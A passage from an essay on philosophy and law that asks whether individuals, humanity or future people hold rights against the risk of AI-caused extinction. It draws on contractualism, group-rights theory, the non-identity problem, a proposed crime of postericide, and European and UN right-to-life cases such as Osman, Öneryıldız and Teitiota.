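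A better argument for favouring identified people starts with a miner who is trapped underground and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, whose claim to escape certain death is stronger than anyone's claim to a two-point reduction in risk. Rüger points out that the miner has priority because he is in the greatest danger, and that knowing his identity doesn't strengthen his claim. But if there were 1,000 other miners, making the mine safer would save twenty lives on average, and Frick concedes that a theory that still favours the trapped miner "goes too far".

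Stefánsson reaches a similar verdict by a different route, arguing that an increase in someone's chance of survival usually matters more the lower that chance was. On this view, taking one person from no chance to near-certain survival is worth more than giving one extra percentage point to each of 100 people who were already fairly safe. This argument also favours people at high risk, whether or not anyone knows their names.

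Norman Daniels, who co-edited the 2015 collection, first thought that the preference for identified victims had no moral force. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, he concluded that reasonable people can disagree about it. There is less to disagree about once we separate being known from being in great danger. The trapped miner is both, so it is easy to think that being known has the moral force that comes from being in danger.

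### Three policies for eight billion people

Vaccine 2 resembles the chemical plant, where deaths are certain but nobody knows whose, and AI-caused extinction resembles the dam. To see whether the difference matters, compare three invented policies for a world of 8 billion people:

- Policy A has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise harms nobody.
- Policy B is certain to kill 80 million people, chosen as if by lot.
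- Policy C is certain to kill 80 million people whose names are on a published list.

Under A, each person's risk of death is 1/100 × 8 billion/8 billion, or 1%. Under B, it is 1 × 80 million/8 billion, also 1%. Under C, it is 100% for the people on the list and zero for everyone else. All three policies cause 80 million deaths on average.

The two versions of contractualism rank them differently. This table shows the strongest complaint that anyone has against each policy, as a share of a complaint against certain death:

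| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Ex post, discounted | 1% | 100% | 100% |

On the ex ante version, A and B are equally bad, because nobody has more reason to fear one than the other. If they brought benefits that made a 1% risk of death worthwhile for every person, the theory would permit both, including the certain killing of 80 million people. As Fried would predict, a utilitarian who counts only people now alive also finds A and B equally bad. A utilitarian who also counts later generations would find A far worse, because nobody would be left to have descendants.

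Someone thinking ex ante could still distinguish A from B by considering more than their own risk of death, which is the same in both. Under B, a person with ten close relatives has almost a 10% chance of losing at least one of them. Under A, nobody would be left to grieve, but everything people hoped to pass on would also be lost.

The ex post row depends on how complaints are discounted for improbability. In 1998 Scanlon argued for weighing burdens without regard to how likely any given person was to bear them. If a complaint keeps its full force however unlikely the harm is, then A, B and C all come out at 100%, but so does anything else that could conceivably kill someone. Curran's version avoids this by discounting a complaint according to the chance that *someone* will have it. That chance is 100% under B but only 1% under A, since in 99 cases out of 100 nobody dies. The complaint against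 A, which might end humanity, is therefore a hundredth as strong as the complaint against B, which would leave 7.92 billion survivors.

This counts against the resident's claim, and Curran draws a similar conclusion from an example about AI. A philanthropist named Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. Or he can fund AI safety research for a country of 100 million people, which faces a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everybody. The research would halve the risk and so save 50 lives on average. If people's risks were independent, Arthur could tell the patients that about 50 others would die without the research. But the whole country will live or die together, so there is no outcome in which 50 people die, and Arthur can be almost sure that the research will save nobody. Curran argues that the patients' complaints are stronger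 both ex ante and ex post.

Arthur is choosing whom to help, whereas the resident objects to being put in danger. A 1% risk is also 20,000 times as large as the five-in-ten-million reduction in risk that the research would give each person. Curran suggests that a small complaint can compete with a large one only if a person may refuse the smaller burden even when accepting it would spare somebody else the larger. A man who sees a child choking across the road should cross to help, even at a tiny risk that a car will kill him, but it is much less clear that he must accept a 1% risk of death. So the resident's complaint may pass a test that the complaints in Curran's example fail. Curran's other argument still applies, however, because even at 1%, restraining AI would very likely save nobody.

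### Objectors with more or less to lose

Contractualism also requires weighing the resident's complaint against those of people who want the project to go ahead. Imagine a patient who is certain to die unless an AI developer finds a cure. The patient's complaint against stopping the project is far stronger than the resident's complaint about a 1% risk. Since contractualism does not add complaints together, the patient's would still be stronger if all 8 billion people had the same complaint as the resident. This resembles the case of the mine with 1,000 other workers, where Frick admitted that his theory went too far. Contractualists could avoid the result by holding that saving one person does not justify killing another, a principle Scanlon leaves room for. They would have to extend it to endangering people, and the resident's complaint would then depend on a rule against harming as well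 as on the size of the risk.

Comparing complaints one at a time can also help the resident's side. The Stanford Encyclopedia adapts a case from the philosopher Rahul Kumar about Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and wants none of the benefits of modern life. Jeb has an ex ante complaint about the risk of falling debris because he gets nothing in return. Contractualists can reply that Jeb gains from living in a society where everyone may pursue their own way of life, even if this creates small risks for others. That reply is much weaker for a 1% chance of extinction, which threatens Jeb's way of life along with everyone else's. On the ex ante version, a person who expects no benefit from advanced AI therefore has a serious complaint about it, even if most people would accept the risk. A developer might answer that principles should depend on what people generally have reason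 to want, but people generally have reason to want to stay alive.

Some philosophers combine the two versions. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harms that happen and the risks people live under. Under Policy B, 80 million people would then have a complaint about death, and everyone would have a complaint about having lived with the risk. Policy A would probably kill nobody, but everyone would still have the complaint about risk, much as the sleeper in the roulette case can complain although the chamber was empty. This is the most useful contractualist view for the resident, who would have a complaint before the catastrophe and keep it even if the catastrophe never came.

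### Whether spreading a risk weakens each complaint

It is tempting to think that the more people share a danger, the less each of them has to complain about. This is true when the number of deaths is fixed. If exactly 80 people will die out of *N*, each person's risk is 80/*N*, which shrinks as *N* grows. When everyone dies together with probability *p*, each person's risk is *p*, whatever the population:

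| People exposed | Each person's risk if exactly 80 die | Each person's risk if there is a 1% chance that all die |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 8 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 8 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1% |

If 8,000 villagers each face a 1% risk of death because exactly 80 of them will die, each person who joins the group slightly lowers the risk to everyone else. This doesn't happen when the 1% is the chance that they all die together, because a newcomer then faces the full 1% and nobody else becomes safer. So if the villagers have a serious complaint about a 1% risk of dying together, each of 8 billion people facing the same risk has one too.

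If the number of deaths stays the same, spreading the risk over more people weakens only the ex ante complaints, which are based on the risk each person faces beforehand. Eighty people still die, and each loses as much as they would have if the risk had been confined to a village. This is why McCarthy's polluter, who pours a chemical into a river so that a million people each bear a tiny risk, seems to be evading responsibility rather than reducing harm.

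A general threat can be of either kind, so knowing that a danger affects the whole population does not tell a judge how much risk the claimant faces. The judge may have other grounds for rejecting the claim, such as the view that elected governments should deal with dangers everyone shares. But the judge cannot treat the claimant's own risk from extinction as small just because so many other people face it.

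## Humanity and future people as holders of rights

Everyone alive can complain about their own risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. But extinction would also end every language and tradition and prevent all later generations from being born. One person's complaint about a 1% risk of death, for example, covers very little of this loss. A right against the rest of it might belong to humanity as a group or to future people.

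### Rights that people hold together

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1988), in *The Nature of Rights*, holds that a person has a right when some aspect of their wellbeing, which he calls an interest, is sufficient reason to hold that someone else has a duty. Many interests are too weak to justify a duty. *Responsibilities that Do Not Derive from Rights* (2008), a blog post about Raz, quotes his example of living in a beautiful, prosperous and tolerant town. Everyone there benefits, but one inhabitant's interest in such a town does not oblige anyone to provide it.

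A public good, such as a town's beauty, is one that everyone in a group can enjoy without leaving less for the others. Raz thought that a group could have a right to a public good that no member has alone, if the members' interests together justify a duty but no single member's interest would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* gives the example of a city where heavy traffic endangers pedestrians. One pedestrian's interest in safety is too small to oblige the city to build a network of walkways, but the interests of all the pedestrians may be enough.

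Protection from an AI catastrophe is also a public good, because a state cannot restrain a dangerous project for one resident only. Suppose restraint would cost a country of 300 million people $100 billion and remove a 1% chance that they all die. Few people would think a state must spend $100 billion to spare one person a 1% risk. But the same spending protects everyone, preventing 3 million deaths on average at about $33,000 each. Contractualists refuse to add up different people's complaints in this way, but Raz writes that "there is nothing essentially non-aggregative about rights".

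On this view, all the residents hold the right jointly. A resident who went to court alone would be asserting a right that belongs to the group, so someone would have to represent the group.

The first of two ways to avoid this result is to complain about the developer instead of the state. Raz says the right to life may include a duty not to endanger others without including a duty to do whatever is necessary to keep them alive. The resident may therefore have an individual right not to be endangered by the developer, and need the group only to demand expensive protection from the state.

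The other is to let one person's right rest partly on other people's interests. Morauta (2005), in *Rights and Participatory Goods*, gives the example of a parent who cares for a severely disabled child and has a right to financial support from the government. The parent's own interest might not justify the support, but the child's interest counts too. Similarly, in Raz's own example, journalists have a right to protect their sources largely because this serves the public. In the same way, each resident could have an individual right to protection that everyone's interests help to justify. This would not automatically let one resident insist on restraining AI when most people would rather take the risk, because the right exists only if the duty is justified, and the benefits that other people would lose count against that duty.

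### Goods that people can only enjoy together

The legal philosopher Denise Réaume argued in 1988 that individuals can have an ordinary right to a public good. Clean air is a public good, but each person breathes it separately, so a factory owner who pollutes a town's air violates the right of each person who breathes it. Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, agrees that rights to clean air pose no special problem for a theory of rights.

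Réaume thinks a right has to belong to a group only when it concerns a participatory good, which one person can enjoy only if others enjoy it too. Examples are friendship, a team game and a lively party. Language is another, since it loses most of its value to a speaker when nobody else knows it.

A participatory good is one that people can enjoy only together, such as a party. Survival is not participatory, because if a catastrophe spared one person, that person would still be alive, though probably miserable. Survival is more like clean air, which benefits each person individually even though the same safeguards protect everyone. An individual can therefore have a right to survival without any need to show that humanity has one.

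Much of what people live for is participatory, however. Catriona McKinnon's *Endangering Humanity* (2017) describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler in which an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after your own death. Scheffler thinks that many people would lose their reasons to continue projects such as looking for a cure for cancer. If he is right, people now alive have a shared interest in there being later generations.

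Réaume would treat a right to such goods as a group right, but she has in mind rights against outsiders. A linguistic minority can demand that the majority let it use its language, but it cannot force its own members to speak it. Humanity seems to have no outsiders, since AI developers are human too. But Réaume exempts a group's own members because making people take part in a culture they do not want would be too burdensome. A rule against endangering everyone does not make developers take part in anything, so humanity could reasonably hold this right against its own members.

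### Humanity as a single right-holder

A stronger claim is that humanity has rights as an entity, much as a company can own a building that none of its shareholders owns. On some theories, only beings that can make choices can have rights. The philosopher Adina Preda concludes that a group would therefore need a procedure for making collective decisions, which humanity lacks. Theories based on interests are less restrictive, but they still require the group to have interests of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a football club that would benefit from dropping a weak player, even though the player wants to stay.

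Humanity's continued existence might be such an interest. The philosopher Larry May compares humanity to a club, which has an interest in its members' safety because harm to them could damage its reputation or even end it. Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman reply that the Nazis harmed the humanity of their Jewish victims, which is different from harming humanity itself. Marmor similarly argues that a party's liveliness is good for the guests and not for the party itself.

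It is also unclear what counts as humanity. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, notes that Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, would include any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. If some AI systems qualified, humanity in Ord's sense would survive even if they killed every human being. A right held by humanity might then not have been violated, even though everyone it was meant to protect was dead. That is a good reason to give the right to people, individually or jointly.

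### People who would not otherwise exist

Future people may hold rights against catastrophe. Someone who buries a bomb with a thirty-year timer under a playground wrongs the child it kills, even if that child was not yet born when the bomb was buried. Unlike the bomb, large policies influence who comes to exist. This creates the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

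Suppose a government can either restrain AI development or let companies race. If it lets them race, AI systems will run a permanently unfree society by 2180, and a woman named Mira will live in it.

1. Mira exists only because her parents conceived a child when they did. If they had waited a month, a different egg and sperm would have produced somebody else.
2. The government's choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After several generations, practically everyone born is someone who would not have existed under the other policy.
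3. Mira's life is worse than a free person's would be, but it is still worth living.
4. If the government had restrained AI, Mira would never have existed. So the race did not make her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
5. The same is true of everybody else alive in 2180. If a policy wrongs only people whom it makes worse off, the race wronged none of them.

Few people accept this conclusion, and the assumption in the last step is the easiest part to reject. In 1986 James Woodward imagined an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because he is Black. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline still wronged him. Mira could likewise say that the race violated her right to freedom, even though she would not exist without it.

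On this reply, future people will have rights whoever they turn out to be. *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2022) summarises an argument of this kind by Christoph Herrler about climate change. Herrler holds that we must enable future generations to exercise their human rights as fully as possible, including those to food, water and a safe place to live.

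Raz's theory makes the reply harder to defend than it looks, because he adds that an interest gives rise to a right only if the duty would make a significant difference to protecting that interest. If AI had been restrained, a different person would have lived in freedom and Mira would never have existed, so the restraint would not have protected her freedom.

Duties owed to whoever fits a certain description avoid this difficulty. Rahul Kumar argued in 2003 that people can have such duties. A woman who plans to have a baby already owes something to whoever will be her child, though she cannot know who that is. A government could likewise owe a free society to whoever lives under its laws in 2180, and restraint would make a great difference to people who fit that description. Mira, who is one of them, can then complain that she did not get what the government owed them. She is the one who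 can suffer, and the description only explains why the duty covers her.

Parfit also objected that people in Mira's position might give up their complaint because they are glad to exist. Some would, but being glad about the result of a decision is different from having consented to it, and anyone who wants to complain would still be free to.

If these replies succeed, future people will have complaints about an AI catastrophe that leaves survivors or leads to a lasting dystopia. They cannot sue before they are born, so someone alive today would have to sue on their behalf, which only some courts allow.

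### When nobody comes afterwards

The replies all depend on Mira existing at some point. If AI kills everyone in 2050, nobody will be alive in 2180, so no one will ever fit the description of the people to whom the government owed a free society. Future people would then have a complaint about a policy that leaves them an oppressive world, but not about one that prevents them from existing.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) argue in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that the moral theories Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick apply to extinction allow merely possible people to have a claim to come into existence. Extinction could then wrong the generations it prevents. But every couple who decided against having a child would also face a claim from the child they might have had. Defenders could say that the couple's freedom outweighs this claim, but they would still have to explain how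 someone who never exists can have a claim.

The duty not to prevent future generations could also exist without being owed to anyone. Raz believed that some moral duties do not come from anyone's rights. For example, he thought the owner of a Van Gogh painting has a duty not to destroy it, although no one has a right to its preservation. If the duty to continue humanity is of this kind, a developer that ends humanity does something terribly wrong beyond killing everyone, but no claimant can include this further wrong in a rights claim.

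Finneron-Burns reached a related conclusion in 2017 by asking what a contractualist could object to in human extinction. She considered four possible reasons for thinking it wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- Rational life and civilisation would be lost.
- Existing people would suffer pain or death.
- People would suffer psychological trauma.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considered four reasons why human extinction might be wrong: it would prevent future people from being born, end civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argued that contractualists can accept only the last two, because neither an unconceived child nor a civilisation can complain on its own behalf. People can still object to the end of civilisation if it would deprive their own lives of meaning. Knowing that an asteroid would destroy the Earth soon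 after their deaths, an example from Samuel Scheffler, might do this.

Who has a complaint therefore depends on how extinction happens. If AI kills everyone, each victim has a complaint about their own death, even if it is painless. But if people gradually stop having children because they prefer the company of AI systems, humanity could disappear without anyone dying early. Lonely or distressed members of the last generation might have a complaint, but the people who were never born would not.

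This also affects how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that leaves a few survivors. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. With 8 billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. For Parfit, the main difference is the loss of everything humanity could still have achieved. On Finneron-Burns's view, people can complain about that loss only as it affects their own lives. So the resident cannot strengthen their complaint by pointing to all the people who would never be born.

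People may also have a complaint about trauma, since fear of extinction can distress them before any catastrophe happens. But this complaint depends on what they believe, so a frightened person would have a stronger complaint than a calm person in equal danger.

### A crime that endangers everyone

McKinnon proposes adding a crime called postericide to international criminal law. She defines it as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". In her sense, humanity is near extinction when a process under way could quickly kill everyone or reduce the population until it cannot recover. She lists AI among the possible causes.

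She bases her argument on human security rather than on the loss of future generations. Human security includes being able to count on being safe tomorrow as well as today. She prefers to think of it as a public good on which people's other rights depend. She doubts that it is simply a right that individuals hold against each other. If it were, and most people stopped having children, they would be violating everyone's right to security and would have a duty to have children.

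Postericide would work like the crime of drunk driving. A prosecutor only has to show that a drunk driver did something the law forbids because it is dangerous, not that the driver hit or nearly hit anybody. A prosecutor could likewise charge someone with postericide before any catastrophe, which is the only useful time to do so. No individual would have to show that the danger singled them out.

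Some theories of international crime do require that victims be singled out. May argues that a crime against humanity must usually target people because they belong to a group smaller than humanity, such as an ethnic or religious group. A threat to everyone would fail this test. McKinnon rejects this part of May's theory and prefers Altman and Wellman's view that widespread violations of basic rights can be enough. Their view is more sensible, because otherwise the law could punish someone for trying to destroy one people but not for recklessly endangering everyone.

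McKinnon also considers whom the offender would wrong. She uses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's idea that criminals must answer to the other members of their political community. If that community is humanity, offenders could answer to future people, or to people alive now who share a duty to preserve just institutions for those who come later. The second version avoids the non-identity problem and still works if there are no future people.

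Including recklessness matters for AI because companies do not intend to kill everyone. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a separate crime of omnicide, which would cover only the intentional destruction of humanity. That crime could apply to a cult that released an engineered pathogen to kill everyone, but not to a company that lost control of its system. For McKinnon, reckless people knowingly create a danger they should not create. Executives who have publicly warned of extinction could hardly deny knowing about the danger, but they could argue that the expected benefits made it permissible.

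Such a law would be of limited use to the resident. They could not start a prosecution. International courts try individuals, so prosecutors would have to connect particular executives with what their company did. McKinnon concedes that the law might also lead powerful people to hide dangerous activities, which could make a catastrophe more likely.

Applying her proposal to AI raises a more basic difficulty. She borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue for when we should act without knowing the exact probability of a disaster. The possible loss must be massive, and the cost of prevention must not be excessive. We must also understand how the disaster would happen and see that the conditions for it are building up. Extinction is clearly a massive loss, but in 2017 McKinnon put AI among the dangers supported by much less evidence or reliable theory than climate change or nuclear war.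 A prosecutor would therefore have to explain how a developer's methods could lead to loss of control, as the resident must under Smith's theory of risk.

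## The state's duty to protect life

Since only prosecutors could charge a developer with a crime, the resident's own complaint has to be that the state is failing to protect their life. In Europe, it would rest on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which begins, "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." Judges have read this as requiring more than a law against killing. *Asserting the Right to Life* traces the state's positive obligations to a 1979 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights about family life. The Court later applied these obligations to killings and disasters, considering at first the safety of one threatened family and later that of anyone in harm's way.

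### One family and one gunman

*Osman v. the United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1998, concerned Paul Paget-Lewis, a London teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, in 1986. He spied on Ahmet, followed Ahmet's friend home, and changed his name to include "Ahmet" and "Osman". In 1987 school staff met the police about him five times in two months. Later that year somebody threw a brick through the Osmans' window, burst their car tyres and jammed their front-door lock with superglue. A psychiatrist saw Paget-Lewis three times and found no mental illness, and the education authority let him teach at other schools. That December, according to the family, he told officials he might "do a sort of Hungerford", referring to the English town where a gunman had killed 16 people in August. The police decided to arrest him for minor criminal damage, but he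 disappeared. In March 1988 he shot Ahmet's father dead and wounded Ahmet.

The family argued that the police should have stopped him. The Court held that in such a case the applicants must establish that:

- the authorities knew, or ought to have known at the time, of a real and immediate risk to life;
- the risk came from someone else's criminal acts and threatened an identified individual or individuals;
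- the authorities failed to take steps within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid it.

The Court limited the duty because nobody could carry out a duty to prevent every possible killing. Policing is difficult, people are unpredictable, and the police have to choose how to use their time and money. Officers must also respect the rights of suspects. But the Court refused to limit the duty to cases of gross negligence or wilful disregard, as the British government wanted.

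The Osmans could name the man they feared, and their fears came true, but they still lost because the Court could find no point at which the police should have realised that the family's lives were in danger. None of the vandalism was life-threatening, and no evidence linked Paget-Lewis to it. If he did mention Hungerford, he was more likely to have been threatening a deputy head teacher, whom he blamed for the loss of his job, than the Osmans. A search or an arrest might have achieved nothing, and the police were entitled to presume him innocent.

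### Protection for strangers

On 8 November 1989, three men robbed a bank in the Milan area. They fled on foot and tried to take over a passing car. When its driver, A. Mastromatteo, accelerated, one of the robbers shot him. The gunman was serving more than fifteen years for attempted murder and armed robbery. A judge had given him two days' leave from prison a week earlier, and he had not gone back. An accomplice was also serving a prison sentence, but another court allowed him out by day to work.

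In *Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002), nobody could have identified the victim in advance, so his father's case would have failed under the *Osman* test. The European Court of Human Rights instead asked whether Italy had met an obligation to give "general protection to society" against violent prisoners. The court used the same words about a real and immediate risk, but applied them to a risk to "members of the public at large". The state had to know about the source of the danger, which it had in its custody, but did not need to know who the victim would be.

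The Court unanimously found that Italy had done enough to prevent the killing. Prisoners had to serve a minimum term and behave well before getting leave, and a judge had to assess whether they were dangerous. The government reported that no more than 1.12% of prisoners on leave had absconded between 1991 and 2001. This evidence was weaker than the Court suggested, because both the figures and one of the safeguards it listed, which dated from 1992, came after the murder. The Court also found nothing in the prisoners' files to warn the judges who released them. The same judge had given leave in September to the gunman's former accomplice, who had also disappeared, but the Court did not think this called for special caution.

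In the later case of *Maiorano v Italy* (2009), by contrast, the Court found a breach after a man serving life for murder killed a woman and her daughter while on day release. *Risk reduction or redemption* warns that a duty to protect unidentified members of the public from convicted offenders could seriously undermine the Court's commitment to rehabilitating prisoners. Protecting everyone from a known danger usually means restricting someone, who in these cases also has rights.

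Judge Giovanni Bonello agreed that Italy had not breached its duty to prevent the Milan killing, but thought it should have compensated the family without proof of fault. He wrote that society and prisoners both gain from prison leave, so the state should share the cost when it goes wrong. Italy already paid no-fault compensation to people harmed by compulsory vaccinations and contaminated blood. His proposal is McCarthy's promise of compensation with the state as guarantor, and like that promise, it fails if nobody survives to be paid.

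### Rules for dangerous activities

Maşallah Öneryıldız lived with twelve relatives in a slum beside a rubbish tip in Ümraniye, a district of Istanbul. In May 1991 court-appointed experts reported that methane from the rubbish could explode and that the tip had no system to prevent this. The nearest homes were 50 metres away. The prime minister's environment office told the local authorities to fix the problem. Istanbul's city council tried to have the report set aside, and later opposed a district mayor's attempt to close the tip. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded, and a landslide of rubbish buried about ten homes. Thirty-nine people died, including nine of Öneryıldız's relatives.

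In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state's primary duty under Article 2 is to have laws and institutions that effectively deter threats to life. For dangerous activities, the rules must cover licensing, operation, security and supervision, and must compel those involved to take practical safety measures. The public has a right to information about the danger, and there must be procedures for finding faults in the process and mistakes by the people responsible. The court rejected Turkey's argument that waste and slums were matters for general policy, and that it had no duty to take preventive measures unless the danger was immediate.

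Turkey had safety regulations, but the tip had never met the technical standards and nobody had enforced them. The Court thought that installing a gas-extraction system in time could have been effective without costing too much. Telling residents about the methane would not have been enough by itself. Turkish experts had assigned a quarter of the blame to the residents for settling there, but the Court refused to hold this against them, because the authorities had tolerated the slum, taxed its residents and sold them services. The Court found a separate breach in the criminal proceedings that followed, in which a Turkish court gave two mayors suspended fines worth less than €10 each.

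The same duty can arise from a natural hazard. Tyrnauz, a Russian town of about 25,000 people in the Caucasus, had mudslides almost every year, and in August 1999 one seriously damaged the dam protecting it. Officials received four warnings over the next eleven months. The state's own monitoring institute advised that, if they could not repair the dam, they should at least post observers in the mountains to raise the alarm. Officials set aside no money and posted no observers. Late on 18 July 2000, mud flooded part of the town. People went home the next morning, and at 1 p.m. a stronger slide destroyed the dam and part of a nine-storey block of flats. The official death toll was eight.

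In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), a case about mudslides, the European Court of Human Rights said that states have more freedom in responding to the weather than in regulating dangers people create. Russia did not have to repair a damaged dam if it could keep residents safe another way. But it had taken no measures at all, and the Court found a breach of Article 2, the right to life. Only one of the five applications concerned the death of a family member. The Court held that Article 2 covered the others too, because the mudslides had clearly threatened the applicants' lives.

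The judges also said that the duty applies to any activity that may put life at stake, "whether public or not". Without that statement, Turkey's responsibility might have seemed to depend on the fact that Istanbul's authorities had set up the tip themselves. A government therefore still has the duty when it leaves a dangerous activity to private companies.

### How the two duties differ

Lawyers call the duty in *Osman* operational because it concerns what officials do about a particular danger, and they call the duty to make and enforce safety rules regulatory.

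| | Operational duty | Regulatory duty |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Officials know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to life | An activity is dangerous, or a known natural hazard threatens an inhabited area |
| Whom it protects | Identified people, or the public when officials are responsible for a known source of danger | Anyone whose life the activity or hazard might endanger |
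| What it demands | Reasonable steps to avert that danger | Licensing, supervision, safety measures, public information and ways of finding faults |

One disaster can involve both operational and regulatory duties. Turkish officials knew about the methane from the experts' report, so they had an operational duty to act. The regulatory failure was older, since the tip had been breaking the technical standards for about twenty years.

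The regulatory duty starts earlier because a state must have rules for running a plant before an explosion is imminent. The Court's reasons for limiting the duty in *Osman* also have less force here, since methane is more predictable than a person and regulating a rubbish tip does not threaten a suspect's presumption of innocence. The concern about money still applies, and the Court leaves governments a wide choice of means.

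### How likely and how soon

The Court has never said how probable a death must be for the risk to count as real. *Failure to remove claims* (2022), an article by the London barristers' chambers Deka Chambers, quotes an English judge, Lord Phillips, who described trying to find a phrase to capture the threshold as "a search for a chimera". He was clear, though, that *Osman* concerned a very high degree of risk.

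The UK Supreme Court was less demanding in *Rabone v Pennine Care* (2012). A hospital let a young psychiatric patient go home on two days' leave, and she killed herself the next day. An expert put her risk of suicide at 5% when she left, rising to 20% two days later. The Court held that this was a real risk, and that a risk is immediate if it is "present and continuing". So a risk can be real even if the person will probably survive. Still, 5% is five times the 1% assumed for the resident, and the hospital knew this patient and had agreed to look after her.

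In practice, whether a risk counts as "real" often depends on the evidence for it. The Osmans lost because the police had no good reason to think that Paget-Lewis would kill anyone, not because the risk fell below a numerical threshold. In Istanbul nobody calculated the probability of an explosion, but experts had explained how one could happen, and the European Court of Human Rights said that neither the reality nor the immediacy of the danger was in dispute.

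The explosion came almost two years after that report, so a risk can be "immediate" even if the harm is more than days or weeks away. The Court reasoned that the risk had existed long before the experts described it, and could only have grown while the tip kept operating in the same way. On this reading, a danger is immediate if it already exists and could cause death at any time. The mudslide case is similar, except that people in Tyrnauz also knew which season to expect mudslides in.

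### Foreseeable threats and distant harm

Outside Europe, the most important guidance on the right to life comes from the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its *General comment No. 36* (2019) describes the right as crucial both to individuals and to society as a whole, and says that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private parties. This standard is broader than the one in *Osman* because it does not require an immediate threat or an identified victim. The Committee also says that a state can breach its duty to protect life even if nobody dies.

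The Committee also wants states to address general conditions in society that may directly threaten life, such as gun violence and frequent industrial accidents. In protecting the environment, states should take account of the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse a failure to prevent serious or irreversible harm. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018), the duty also covers people outside a state's territory whose right to life the state's activities affect in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way.

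General comments are not binding, and the Committee has been more cautious when individuals have complained to it. Ioane Teitiota, from the low-lying Pacific state of Kiribati, asked New Zealand for asylum because rising seas were contaminating the drinking water and causing violent disputes over land. New Zealand sent him home in 2015, and he complained that this violated his right to life. The Committee agreed to consider the complaint because he had given enough evidence of an imminent risk, according to Climate Case Chart's *UN Human Rights Committee Views Adopted on Teitiota Communication*. But in 2020 it found no violation. According to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law, it concluded that New Zealand's decision was not clearly arbitrary or a manifest error.

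Teitiota's claim was difficult because everyone in Kiribati faced much the same conditions. As the human rights organisation GI-ESCR summarises the rule, the risk must be personal, and general conditions are enough only in extreme cases. Two Committee members dissented. Duncan Laki Muhumuza accepted the rule but thought the Committee had set the threshold too high for someone who struggled to get water and grow food. Vasilka Sancin thought New Zealand should have had to show that Teitiota would have safe water, instead of leaving him to prove he would not.

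This rule can still help the resident, because in an extreme case a general danger is a personal risk to everyone exposed to it, even if no one is at greater risk than anyone else. In *Ioane Teitiota v. New Zealand* (2020), for example, the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that the risk of a whole country disappearing under the sea is so extreme that living conditions there may become incompatible with the right to life before the country is submerged. But Teitiota's case was about his removal to Kiribati, so the Committee considered what he would face on arrival, not whether New Zealand had to make Kiribati safe.

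The Committee dealt with a state's duty to its own residents in *Billy v Australia* (2022). People from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait said that without urgent action their homes would become uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. The majority found no violation of the right to life, reasoning that that timeframe left Australia time to protect the islanders or, if necessary, relocate them. Australia was also building seawalls. The Committee did find that Australia had been too slow to protect the islanders' homes, family life and culture, which rising seas were already damaging.

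The majority's argument about time is weak. Suppose the sea will cover an island in 12 years and a seawall takes eight years to build. A ruling will help the islanders only if it comes in the next four years. After that, the danger will be closer, but the wall cannot be finished in time. Courts should therefore compare the time left before the harm with the time protection takes. This test would not let people sue over every distant danger, because a state that could build the wall in a year would still have 11 years to start. It also explains why the two-year gap in Istanbul did not excuse the council, which could have installed a gas-extraction system at any point but did nothing.

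### A claim before anyone dies

A state can have a duty to regulate for everyone's benefit without owing that duty to each person separately. Under Raz's theory of rights, for example, a group can have a right to protection that no member has alone. So the duty to regulate does not automatically give an individual resident a claim, let alone one that can be brought before the risk has killed anyone.

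The best reason to allow a complaint before anyone dies is that protection otherwise comes too late. Courts already judge a state by what it knew before the deaths. By 1992 the council had read the experts' report but had not removed the gas. The explosion showed that the experts were right, but did not make the council's earlier inaction worse. If Öneryıldız had complained in 1992, the evidence about the danger would have been almost the same, and a ruling in his favour could have saved his family. And if a danger would kill everyone, a court that waits for deaths can never enforce the duty.

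The case law only partly supports this. In all five Strasbourg right-to-life cases above, people had died before anyone complained to the Court. Even the survivors from Tyrnauz were complaining about mudslides they had lived through. When the Court has found a breach of Article 2 without proof that the danger had harmed a particular applicant, as in *Cannavacciuolo v Italy* (2025) on illegal waste dumping near Naples, the hazard has been local. In the Swiss climate case, the Court relied on the right to private and family life and left open whether Article 2 applied.

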